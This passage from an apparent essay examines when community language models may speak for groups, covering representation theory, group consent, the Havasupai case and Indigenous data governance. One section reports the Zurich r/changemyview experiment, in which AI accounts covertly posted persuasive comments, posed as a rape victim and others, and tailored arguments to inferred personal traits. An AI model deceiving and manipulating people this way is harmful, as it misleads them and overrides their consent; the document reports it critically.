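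The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability through sanctions from accountability through giving reasons. She favours choosing representatives who already share the aims of the people they represent, and keeping sanctions in reserve. Fine-tuning is similar, since the company tries to make the model agree with the group in advance. But the company has to supply the reasons, because a chatbot's explanation of its answer is just more generated text, and the group can't hold the chatbot to anything.

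Pitkin's formal tests set no standard for a representative's conduct, so an authorized model could describe its group terribly and still pass. The tests also apply only to a group that can make decisions. Adults under 30 have no body that could authorize or dismiss anyone, so on a strict reading nobody could speak for them, even if they badly needed a spokesperson.

### Claims that an audience accepts or rejects

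Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that Pitkin treats the represented group as already known. Would-be representatives also describe the group, and their description shapes who people think the group is. In the 2005 British general election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard presented the British as deeply worried about immigration and himself as the answer. Many voters didn't recognise themselves in this description, and his claim to represent them failed.

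Saward breaks a claim to represent a group into five parts. A maker presents a subject as standing for an object, which is related to a referent, and addresses the claim to an audience. For a Catholic chatbot, the maker is the company, the subject is the chatbot, and the referent is the actual Church. The object is the Church as the company depicts it through the documents it picked and the instructions it wrote. The audience is whoever the company addresses. The distinction between object and referent is useful to a builder because it shows that choosing a corpus is part of making the object. A folder labelled "right-leaning news", for example, is an object that somebody made.

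Saward argues that representation does not exist until an audience responds. People can always "read back" a claim by disputing it, and Saward imagines them asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" A claim can also silence people, because its maker may take over the voice it gives them. Elsewhere, Saward suggests asking what the people subject to a claim think of it and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims. A builder would therefore have to show that members had seen the model and could dispute it publicly, and show what they said when they did.

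The audience that judges a claim to represent a group need not be the group itself. Wilker, in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation*, points out that it can be political decision-makers. Ministers might accept a chatbot as a guide to what young people want, even if young people have never heard of it. *Representation as claims-making* (2010) makes the related objection that attention to performance can obscure responsiveness to the people represented. The objection holds if someone uses Saward's theory as a test of legitimacy, though Saward offered it mainly as a description of how representation works. A builder should count only the group's own reaction as acceptance, and not subscriptions, since subscribers may not belong to the group.

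Silence is also weak evidence of authorization. Townsend and Lupin describe spokespeople who gain authorization by taking on the role without anyone objecting, but in those cases the group knows about the spokesperson and comes to accept the arrangement. Such acceptance is plausible in a village meeting, but much less so for a chatbot most members have never used.

### Speaking for people with less power

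In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff asks when anyone may speak for people who are unlike them or less privileged, and gives no single answer. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014) set out the two worries she starts from. The first is that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether listeners should believe them. The second is that privileged people have often deepened the oppression of less privileged people by speaking for them.

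People could speak only for their own group, but groups have no clear edges. They could also speak only for themselves, but Alcoff rejects this as a general rule because silence also has effects, some people are in no position to speak for themselves, and withdrawing can be a way to avoid criticism. Alcoff instead asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their own position bears on what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at its likely effects. A company building a model could apply this by publishing a statement on who profits from the model, how the company is related to the group, who is responsible for mistakes, and whom officials might stop consulting once the model exists.

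Alcoff also holds that speaking about others is as problematic as speaking for them, since both depend on the speaker's own interpretation of who the others are. Alcoff is right about the harm, because a bad description of autistic people can damage them as much as a bad spokesperson can. The distinction between the chatbots in the mining example still helps a builder decide when permission is necessary, though it is little help in predicting harm. Better evidence can correct a description, but a concession made without permission remains unauthorized even if most members turn out to like the terms.

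The main weakness of the guidelines is that a company can follow all of them alone. It can reflect honestly on its motives, write everything down and launch the model without ever giving the group a chance to refuse.

### Spokespeople whom nobody elected

*Speaking for Others* (Salkin, 2024) deals with groups that have no representative under Pitkin's formal tests. An informal political representative is a person or group that an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on public matters, although no election or other systematic procedure chose them. If a woman complains to the city council about traffic on her street, and the councillors treat her as speaking for her neighbours, she becomes their informal representative, perhaps without knowing it.

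Audiences make someone a group's spokesperson in four ways. They attribute the person's statements to the group, treat the person as a credible source on it, rely on the person to learn what members want, or invite the person to stand in for the group. People could easily do all four with a chatbot that carries a group's name, so a model meant only to speak about a group can end up speaking for it. Disclaimers may not prevent this. Townsend and Lupin note that audiences sometimes keep treating people as spokespeople despite their repeated denials.

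Salkin is clear that an audience's treatment isn't authorization, and proposes a test for audiences. They may treat someone as speaking for a group only if four conditions hold, which Salkin lists in a summary of the book:

- It is reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group in that context.
- The person is willing to do it.
- The group has authorized the person, or would do so.
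- There is no presumption against treating the person this way, or something has rebutted it.

Salkin writes about people and organizations, so with a chatbot the willing party would be the company. Where oppressors justified their rule by claiming that a people couldn't govern itself, Salkin holds that there is a presumption against outsiders speaking for that people without deferring to it. An outsider can overcome this presumption only with the group's authorization and while in active conversation with its members. Most companies that might build a model of a colonized people would have to meet that standard.

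Authorization also gives a representative more discretion and the power to make concessions. In some cases it lets the representative criticise members who don't honour a commitment made for them. The American educator Booker T. Washington made a promise for Black Americans without a vote authorizing him to do so. In an 1895 speech in Atlanta, he told an audience of Black and white southerners that the wisest Black Americans thought it foolish to agitate for social equality, and pledged their patient help to white southerners. W. E. B. Du Bois became a persistent critic of Washington.

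In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin says undocumented Americans may need outsiders to represent them informally because they risk deportation if they speak publicly. A community language model could conceivably do this, provided nobody could trace its output back to the people whose words trained it. Salkin would still expect whoever represents an oppressed group to consult its members, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent.

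The third condition is the weakest. A company that believes in its product will easily imagine that the group would authorize it. Members also have little recourse. As Salkin writes, "One cannot, after all, impeach the unelected." Salkin's partial answer is that groups can have many informal representatives, who compete and correct one another. This works less well once one of them gets most of the attention. The journalist George Monbiot complained that world leaders treated the singer Bono as the representative of poor Africans and so didn't invite poor Africans to speak. A cheap, always available chatbot could displace members in the same way, so its builder should have to show that officials who use it still talk to members of the group.

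### Who can authorize what

The pope and the bishops hold the Catholic Church's teaching office and decide what counts as its doctrine. Under canon 216 of Church law, no undertaking may call itself Catholic without the consent of the competent Church authority. A builder who wants a model to speak for the Church therefore knows whom to ask. The builder needs a bishop's permission only for a model that speaks for Church doctrine, not for one that reports what Catholics themselves think.

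Most faiths have nothing comparable. A Baptist congregation governs itself, and in Sunni Islam scholars and councils issue opinions that other Muslims may or may not accept. Each body can authorize a model for those who recognise its authority. An accurate product name would include the council or congregation, since nobody can authorize "the Muslim answer" for all Muslims.

A tribal government, like other governments, can make a formal decision for its people, and that decision can stand even if some members dislike it. But a model's builder has to find out who governs. At Six Nations of the Grand River in Ontario, an elected council and a hereditary council of chiefs each claim to govern, so one council's signature may not settle whether the community has authorized the model.

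Party officers can authorize a model of the party's platform, and their authorization should lapse when the platform changes. Their authority doesn't extend to a model of the views of the party's voters, who never promised to agree with the platform.

It is harder to decide who can authorize a model for an ethnic minority with rival organizations. Each organization can speak for its own members, but Brubaker's work in Cluj suggests that even well-known organizations may not reflect what ordinary people care about. A builder who picked one would be taking sides in the rivalry. It seems better to build separate models, each named for the organization that approved it, or a single model that describes the disagreement without representing anyone.

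On Reddit, the person who starts a forum becomes its first moderator and can appoint others, so members usually haven't voted for their moderators. Moderators write and enforce the rules, and they often know a lot about who takes part. They can decide whether a builder may recruit or post a notice on the forum, but their role doesn't entitle them to license the members' opinions. A moderator of r/Conservative plainly can't authorize a model to speak for American conservatives. If moderators hold an open vote on a model, the result is better evidence of members' consent than the moderators' own approval, though it still covers only the people who noticed the vote.

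### Three products that carry a group's name

Matthew Harvey Sanders's company Longbeard launched the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI in 2023. The Latin term "magisterium" means both the Church's authority to teach and what it teaches, so the name alone suggests a large claim. The company's website calls the product the "World's #1 answer engine for the Catholic Church". According to *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a*, an article in Forbes' Croatian edition, the chatbot uses existing Gemini and GPT models together with more than 32,000 Church texts. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) gave the number as 27,000. The collection has apparently grown, and someone has to choose which texts to include.

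Several respected Catholics and Catholic institutions have had dealings with the product. Father Michael Baggot, who teaches at two pontifical universities in Rome, sits on its scholarly advisory board, according to On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* reports that a 2024 conference at the Pontifical Oriental Institute showcased the product. Ang (2025), writing from another pontifical university, counts Longbeard among "Catholic institutions" in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*.

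In Salkin's terms, these are audiences that confer credibility but not authorization. The company can ignore an adviser, and a conference has no power over doctrine. According to Mint's *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI*, Sanders hopes the pope will regard the company as soldiers in his service. That shows willingness, which meets one of Salkin's four conditions. To show authorization, the company would need a document in which a bishop or Vatican office approves the product and states what the approval covers.

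How much this matters depends on what the chatbot does. If it only finds and quotes Church documents, it speaks about Catholic teaching, and users can check the quotations. But Sanders has larger ambitions. *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026) reports the view that AI could be among the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history, and the Church evangelizes in its own name. Longbeard's planned model, Ephrem, is supposed to recommend prayers, habits and virtues, like a "saint in your pocket".

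Zagano (2025), a Catholic scholar who has long argued for women deacons, complained in Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching* that the product's programmers and bots seem to look for documents they like and ignore others. One opinion column can't establish how the system selects its sources, but it is the kind of "reading back" that Saward describes. Sanders's claim of millions of users in 190 countries doesn't answer the complaint. The builder should respond by publishing a list of sources and the reasons for leaving others out.

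Latimer, a chatbot founded by the American entrepreneur John Pasmore, adds material on Black and Hispanic history and culture to existing language models. Its sources include the archive of the *New York Amsterdam News*, a respected Black newspaper. The newspaper can license its archive, but neither it nor any other single organization can authorize anyone to speak for Black Americans. Users therefore have good reason to treat Latimer as a better-informed source about Black history, but not as the voice of Black Americans.

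Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which presents its chatbot, Humain Chat, as rooted in Arabic language and Islamic culture. The Saudi state can authorize a model to speak for the Saudi state, but most Arabic speakers and the great majority of Muslims live elsewhere. Salkin discusses a similar case in which Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, opposed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an emissary of "the entire Jewish people". Netanyahu had been elected by Israelis, not by American Jews, and one critic cited a figure of 52% of American Jews in favour of President Obama's diplomacy with Iran.

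### Who controls the consultation

Engelmann and Susser explain why inviting members of the group to help, as many builders would, may not be enough. Accuracy can't settle who should decide how to portray the group, because someone first has to say what an accurate portrayal would be, and members disagree about that. Bringing members in moves the decision closer to the group, but the institution that runs the process can still control who takes part, what they may discuss and whether anything they say changes the model. Participation can therefore range from a token gesture to real influence.

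The training method can also undo participation. A developer might recruit raters from every part of a community and then average out their disagreements, as ordinary RLHF does. It could instead weight the raters' judgments, train separate models for different subgroups, or keep several answers, and each method would represent the group differently. If the developer chooses the method after the participants' involvement has ended, they have no say in the most important decision.

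Even so, there is a good case that some consultation is better than none. If autistic people had been consulted, they could at least have said that they wanted accommodations. Engelmann and Susser also see value in participation, partly because it exposes political choices that claims of accuracy conceal. A builder that waited for a perfect process would in practice rely on its staff's guesses.

Consulting a community nearly always improves a model as long as the builder's claims about it stay the same. Consultation becomes dangerous when the builder uses it to claim that the model speaks for the group rather than just about it. Suppose a company interviews twelve members of a community, ignores most of what they say and advertises a model "developed with the community". Users will trust it more than a model presented as the work of outsiders, the twelve will seem to have approved something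 they didn't, and anyone who objects will be told that the community has already been consulted. That is worse than no consultation, even if the interviews fixed a few errors.

According to Forbes, Anthropic invited 15 Christian leaders to its San Francisco office to discuss how chatbots should handle personal questions, including ones about faith, relationships and self-harm. The company chose the guests, and 15 people can't speak for Christianity. But Anthropic presents Claude as a general assistant, not a Christian model, so the meeting only had to produce useful advice. If a company wanted to sell a Christian model on the strength of such a meeting, it should publish who chose the participants, which subjects were off limits, what changed as a result and, most importantly, whether the participants could have stopped the release.

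Engelmann and Susser want questions of just recognition decided collectively and in public. But somebody has to convene that discussion, and others can challenge that person's authority, so a builder has no clear stopping point. Where a group has institutions that its members already recognise, starting with them is a reasonable way out of this regress. If it has none, the builder can keep to the weaker claim of speaking about the group rather than for it.

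### Dissenters and minorities inside the group

An authorized spokesperson can still neglect part of the group. Salkin cites the historian Barbara Ransby's criticism of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a leading American civil rights organization. Its founders focused mainly on voting and dignified treatment in public places, but many Black southerners were destitute sharecroppers who could hardly afford a bus fare even after desegregation. If a spokesperson puts the better-off members first, outsiders don't hear what the poorer ones need, and inequality within the group can grow. A model trained on the statements of a group's best-known organizations would probably reproduce their priorities, and asking those organizations to approve the model wouldn't reveal the problem.

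For this reason, a builder can't rely on authorization alone. Fraser's test of equal standing applies inside a group too, so its leaders' decisions aren't final. A religious body may be entitled to approve a model of its teaching, but a builder may still block output telling a woman that she has no right to leave her husband.

Dissenters can also end up helping to represent views they reject. Salkin calls people "conscripted" if an audience treats them as speaking for a group without their knowledge or against their will. Someone who joined a forum to argue with its majority might find that a builder has used their posts to train "the forum's" model. The poster has then helped to represent the majority's view, even if the moderators gave permission for the training.

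Not every dissenter should have a veto. A Catholic who disagrees with the Church about contraception can't reasonably stop the Church from authorizing a model that states its doctrine, because the Church holds that doctrine whether or not every member agrees. The same person can reasonably object if the model outputs "Catholics believe" instead of "the Church teaches". Dissenters have a stronger complaint in a group without a teaching office, since there is no official position for the model to reproduce. Salkin suggests that it may sometimes be better to treat one group as two, or ten, each with its own representatives. A builder who keeps hearing the same objection from the same part of a community should consider giving those people their own model, if they want one, or taking the community's name off the existing one.

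## Getting consent from members and from the group

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers as one Baptist congregation would, and plans to train it on 15 years of posts from the congregation's message board. Everyone who posted can allow or refuse the use of their own words. The congregation governs itself, so its members' meeting can also give or refuse group consent, which is permission from the group as a body. There are four possible outcomes:

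- The members and the congregation both agree. The meeting votes for the project, and the developer uses only posts by the 120 people who signed up.
- The members agree but the congregation refuses. The developer buys posts from 120 people for $50 each, and the meeting then votes against the model.
- The congregation agrees but some members don't. The meeting sells the whole archive to pay for a new roof. The archive includes posts about a miscarriage by a woman who has since moved away, and who would have refused if anyone had asked her.
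- Nobody agrees. The board was open to search engines for a week, and the developer copied it.

When the developer buys posts one by one, the 120 permissions are valid, but the model's output will also show how the rest of the congregation talks about divorce or debt, because people on a shared board answer and describe one another. When the meeting sells the archive, its vote allows the developer to use the congregation's name, but it can't replace a woman's own consent to the use of her account of her miscarriage.

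A group's refusal has limits too. A former member doesn't need the congregation's permission to publish her own story of how it treated her after a divorce. The refusal carries the most weight when someone wants to use the congregation's name or conversations that many members took part in.

### The Havasupai case

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The best-known dispute involves the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that in 1989 members asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was becoming more common among them. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* recounts that in May 1990 the tribal council authorized a study of whether the disease had a genetic link, and the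 team started collecting blood.

Two accounts conflict on what the donors agreed to. In one, about 400 people signed a form that let the researchers "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". In the other, the team took about 100 samples in 1990 and another 130 over the next few years, and never sought written informed consent. In both, the donors thought the research was about diabetes.

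The team didn't find the link it was looking for. Researchers then used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration, and shared samples with other institutions. The university's ethics board had approved work on schizophrenia as well as diabetes, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, but tribe members said nobody had made this clear to them. The tribe learned of the other studies in 2003, when a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a dissertation presentation.

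If the donors did sign the broad form, they permitted more than the council did. Schizophrenia is arguably a "behavioral/medical disorder", so the form might have covered research on it, but the council had authorized only research on diabetes. Neither the form nor the council's authorization plausibly covered research on migration.

The objections also concerned the whole tribe. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) reports that the Havasupai considered the work on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatizing, and that the migration research contradicted their religious account of their origins. Those harms also affect people who never gave blood. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that a group can suffer stigma whenever its name stays attached to the samples, so removing the donors' names wouldn't have prevented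 the harms. A community language model nearly always carries the group's name, because it is built to represent that group.

The tribe and individual members sued separately in 2004. A federal judge dismissed the individuals' claim that they hadn't given informed consent. A state court then threw out the remaining cases over how the plaintiffs had filed notice of them, but the Arizona Court of Appeals revived them in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). Under an April 2010 settlement, the university paid $700,000 to 41 members, returned the samples and agreed to help with a clinic and a high school. The settlement left open whether going beyond the council's permission was unlawful in itself.

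Later rules only partly close the gap. Taiwanese law requires group consent for research on the island's Indigenous peoples and for publication of the results, according to *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia*. But *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* reviewed 38 guidelines and found that some suggested asking for broad consent to "future research", which leaves researchers to decide what that includes.

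### Which groups a builder should ask

Not every group can give consent the way a tribe can. In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, Weijer and Emanuel (2000) matched each protection to the features a community needs for it to work. Group consent, for instance, requires leaders with the authority to give it. Some communities call for both consent and consultation, some for consultation alone, and some for no added protection. The 23 protections in guidelines for research with Aboriginal communities might all suit a group as cohesive as the Amish, but the full list would be hard to apply to Ashkenazi Jews, who have no comparable organization.

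*Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research* (2007) distinguishes harm that people suffer because they belong to a group from harm to an organized group with interests of its own. A chatbot that makes young women sound frivolous could harm young women, but they have no organization that could be harmed or asked for consent. If a chatbot misstates a union's position on a strike, it harms the union itself.

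For community language models, this suggests that builders should ask for group consent wherever there is a body entitled to give it. If the community is a forum, or an ethnic minority without a common institution, they should consult its members, preferably ones who disagree with one another. For a statistical category, builders can get only individual consent.

The bioethicist Eric Juengst doubts that group consent works even where there are leaders to ask. *Groups as gatekeepers to genomic research* argues that geneticists really study demes, or breeding populations, which nobody can identify before the research begins. Researchers who want permission must therefore ask a social group as a proxy, which exposes that group to risks its approval can't protect it from. *Group identity and human diversity* (1998) adds that treating social groups as holders of rights over genetic research wrongly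 suggests that the groups have a genetic basis.

If a builder collects posts from a Catholic forum and asks a bishop to approve the model, the builder is assuming that the forum's users represent Catholics. The builder has defined the group by choosing whom to ask, and the bishop's approval makes that definition look official. A builder can also look for a leader who is likely to approve.

Part of Juengst's argument is weaker for language models than for genetics, because a model can be named after a social group, while no product carries the name of a deme (a local breeding population). A model called "Catholic" affects Catholics no matter who wrote its corpus, so they have a stake in it. Juengst's two remedies also carry over quite well. The first is to avoid targeting socially defined groups, which a builder can do by naming the model after the forum. The second is to warn participants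 about risks to groups they care about, so that each can weigh those risks before agreeing.

A commentary listed by UNC Bioethics (2016) proposes letting people create their own communities instead of having researchers define them. A builder could invite people to form an association for the project, with its own vote. That would settle who may consent, but the model would represent only the people who joined.

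Seeking consent can also harm a community. Synapse's *Community consent neither a ceiling nor a floor* (2025) warns that researchers may stir up conflict inside a community, and treats consent as the foundation for the community's ongoing role in governing its data. A builder should therefore ask the group how it wants to decide before asking for a decision.

### Public posts and platform terms

Much of the text that builders want is already public, and the legal permission to use it often comes from a platform. Reddit's users own their posts but give Reddit a broad licence. OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train on its content, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Such an agreement may make the training lawful, but it doesn't show that any author or forum agreed to a model that speaks as them, because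 nobody asked them.

Academic researchers often study a community's posts without asking its members or the group. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) studied a public lymphoma forum whose terms allow research on posts without further consent. *What Parents Can See* (2026) analysed posts by parents and teenagers about AI companions, also without consent. It argues that asking was impractical at that scale and would have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures. To protect the posters, the team published no usernames, paraphrased every excerpt so that a search couldn't lead back to its author, and did not share the corpus.

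Those reasons are fairly good for a study that reports patterns, but much weaker for a model, which can reproduce a distinctive sentence word for word and uses the forum's voice in ways its members never saw. Accepting that researchers may read a post about chemotherapy doesn't mean accepting a chatbot that speaks as a lymphoma patient.

Disputes give some idea of what members expect, though they mostly reflect the views of people upset enough to complain. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that one paper based on public posts drew so many complaints from the community it described that its researchers retracted it. They had obtained ethical approval, which is unusual. A 2021 review found that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies it examined mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

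In November 2024, an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published a dataset of one million public posts from the social network Bluesky for machine-learning research. Bluesky makes its public posts easy to collect, but many users objected, and the employee soon removed the dataset and apologised. Other people then published larger ones, and the users had no way to stop anyone who didn't cooperate as the employee had.

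### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that University of Zurich researchers sought ethical review in April 2024 for four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation. One of the studies would place chatbots in online forums. The faculty's ethics committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

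From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments without disclosing the use of AI, which broke the forum's rules. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 comments in the archive that moderators later released. The Decoder gives 1,783, the figure from the researchers' draft.

The experiment compared three kinds of comment. The first was generic. The second was tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. The third, which the researchers called "Community Aligned", came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote sixteen candidate replies and a model picked the winner in a tournament.

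The fine-tuned version was in effect a community language model. It had learned from the forum's most persuasive writing, and the researchers had it post there as if it were a member.

The accounts posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person claims to an identity in 42.9% of the comments. The instructions for guessing users' personal details also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

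The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum on April 26 in a post titled *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments about values to personalized and fine-tuned ones without going back to the ethics committee.

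The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

They argued in their defence that the subject mattered to society and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. That explains why they didn't tell the people they were trying to persuade, but they could have asked the moderators without spoiling the study. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst similarly compares moderators to a school administration, whose consent researchers need before they study the pupils. When researchers can't ask participants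 beforehand, Hurst would still require them to tell participants as soon as possible and let them remove their data.

The moderators objected to researchers manipulating members, rather than to all research using the forum. One told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially when researchers ask first. Their post described OpenAI's work as more ethical because it tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum. The case is strong evidence against releasing a model into a community without permission, but it is little evidence about whether members would accept training for research. Whether they would accept a commercial product is a separate question.

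### What to put in the request

In a workable request, the developer might ask the congregation for permission to fine-tune a named model on board posts from 2011 to 2026. The model would answer visitors' questions on the congregation's website and be labeled as AI. The developer would not sell it, let it post elsewhere or use it to predict any member's opinions. Permission would last two years.

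An important part of the consent form is the list of uses it excludes. The Havasupai form failed because "behavioral/medical disorders" could mean almost anything, and "to improve AI" would be just as vague. PRIM&R's *Community Research, Ethics, and the Impact of the Havasupai Case* recommends consent documents that people can understand and, for broad consent, a discussion with community leaders. A builder could also show people twenty sample answers, including some bad ones, because few people can tell from a description what a model trained on their words will produce.

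The builder should first ask the body that can speak for the group, then each person whose posts it wants, including those who have left. People who never posted but appear in other people's posts can't realistically give consent, so the builder should remove identifying details about them. Before release, the builder should show the finished model to the group and ask again, much as Taiwanese law treats publication as a separate decision. A new use, a new owner or the end of the two years should also require asking again, and silence in response to any of these requests should count as a refusal.

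For a forum with 300,000 accounts, it may be impossible to get each member's consent in advance. A public notice with a long opt-out period is better than nothing, but it reaches mainly active members, and a builder who relies on it shouldn't claim that the members consented. A smaller corpus from people who agreed is often better, even if it makes the model less fluent.

### Paying members or the group

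If contributors are selling their writing, the builder has to decide whom to pay. Paying per post rewards the most talkative members and gives them even more influence over the model. Paying only the group can leave contributors with nothing, while large individual payments can tempt poorer members to accept terms they dislike. Splitting the money between a flat fee per contributor and a fund that the group controls avoids the worst of these problems.

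The Mozilla Data Collective, a British social enterprise set up by the Mozilla Foundation, runs a marketplace where organizations share datasets on their own terms. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced in May that uploaders could set a price and keep the whole licence fee, while buyers would pay the platform a separate 5%. Uploaders can also vet each request before a download. Paid datasets launched on July 30, 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Mozilla Data Collective*. If a language association charges $10,000 for recordings by 400 speakers, the buyer pays $10,500 and the association receives $10,000, which is $25 per speaker if split equally.

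The platform pays whoever uploads a dataset. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel et al., 2026) describes the feature as a way for communities to get paid for their data, which is true if the community is the uploader. A dataset's owner can govern it as a co-operative or a trust, but paid listings are open to any verified organization, according to Pangeanic (2026), a language-data company among the first to join. What the speakers receive depends on the uploader's arrangements with them.

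Mozilla Data Collective doesn't guarantee consent either. It reviews every organization and dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). But under its *Terms of Service* (2025), which predate the payment feature, uploaders must vouch that they hold all the necessary consents, and Mozilla accepts no responsibility for verifying a dataset's legality or enforcing its licence. A builder who buys a dataset there should still ask to see what the contributors agreed to.

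### Withdrawal after training

When the university returned the Havasupai's blood, it prevented further experiments on those samples, but nobody could take back findings that researchers had already presented. Withdrawing text from a model has a similar limit. Let $\theta(D)$ be the model's parameters after training on a corpus $D$, and let $D_i$ be the part that one person wrote. Someone who withdraws would like the builder to use

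$$\theta(D \setminus D_i),$$

the parameters that training would have produced without their text. If the builder only deletes $D_i$ from the corpus, the model in use is still $\theta(D)$.

Deletion is still worth doing, because it keeps the text out of the next version and out of any future leak. But the builder has to be able to find the text to delete it. Removing every trace of authorship from a corpus protects privacy but makes withdrawal impossible, which is another reason to keep each post linked to a code name. Deletion also doesn't affect copies that other people hold, as the Bluesky users discovered.

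To get $\theta(D \setminus D_i)$, the builder has to fine-tune the base model again on the remaining text. For small models like the six in *Modular Pluralism*, each trained with one pass over its corpus, this should take little enough compute to do every few months. Retraining a model built from scratch, like Longbeard's, takes far more. Even after fine-tuning again, the base model may have learned from the same public posts, and the builder usually can't retrain it. Machine unlearning techniques adjust the existing parameters to get a similar result with less compute. However, they can hide text without fully removing its influence, so a builder shouldn't promise that they are equivalent to retraining.

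Retraining also does little to change how the model portrays the group. If one of 120 contributors leaves, the new model will probably describe the congregation, including the person who left, almost exactly as the old one did. The group itself would have to withdraw to end that portrayal.

Juengst asked in *Group identity and human diversity* whether groups whose consent is required should also have a right to withdraw. They can have that right if each community has a separate model, because the builder can take one model offline and delete the parameters that fine-tuning added without changing the base model or the other communities' models. In a system that averages several models, removing one shifts the balance among the rest. The pool in *Modular Pluralism* has six models, two of them right-leaning. If one right-leaning model is withdrawn and the rest keep equal weights, the right-leaning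 share drops from 33% to 20%, so the builder has to set the weights again.

Removing the model doesn't undo answers people have already read or saved, and other developers may have trained on its output. If the builder has published the model's parameters for download, anyone with a copy can keep running it. A builder who promises a group the right to withdraw should keep the parameters private or get the group's explicit agreement to an irreversible release.

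## Applying Indigenous data governance to a language model

The Baptist congregation can end its model only if the developer cooperates, because the developer holds the parameters. Many Indigenous peoples have concluded that they should themselves hold their data and the computers that store it. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, use and sharing of data about them, their lands and their knowledge. Since the late 1990s, its supporters have written principles and licences, mainly for research data and recordings. A builder can adapt most of them to a language model.

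### Why Indigenous peoples' claims are different

Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the present states existed, and many still have their own laws and institutions. The British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, New Zealand's founding document, in 1840. Kukutai (2024) writes in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the treaty upholds Māori authority over their taonga, or treasures, and that tribal leaders now count data among these. A political party or an online forum has no such agreement with a state.

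For this reason *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026), a project with Inuit partners in Arctic Canada, calls Indigenous communities rights holders rather than stakeholders. As rights holders, they make the decision instead of giving advice that a builder can reject.

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, recognises rights that belong to peoples as well as to their individual members. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures. A training corpus would draw on these same materials, and one storyteller's consent doesn't waive the whole people's right to them. But the declaration isn't a binding treaty, so a people usually needs domestic law to enforce it.

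There is also a record of extraction, which includes the Havasupai blood samples. Erena Mikaere works for Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that runs data projects for New Zealand's tribal leaders. In RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026), Mikaere compares the taking of Māori data with the earlier taking of land, language and children. Decades of repression had left only one in four Māori able to speak the language by 1960, according to ITU's *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*. A foreign company that sells a Māori-speaking product today is profiting from a language that survived despite state repression.

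### OCAP and CARE

OCAP is a set of principles from First Nations in Canada. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, which owns the trademark, defines its four parts roughly as follows:

- Ownership: a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information.
- Control: it may govern every stage of research and data management that affects it, from planning to the use of the results.
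- Access: it can get at information about itself wherever someone holds it, and it decides who else may.
- Possession: it physically holds the data, which lets it assert and protect its ownership.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, issued the CARE principles in 2019:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
- Authority to control: others should recognise their rights in the data and their power to govern it.
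- Responsibility: people who work with the data must show how they are using it to support self-determination and collective benefit.
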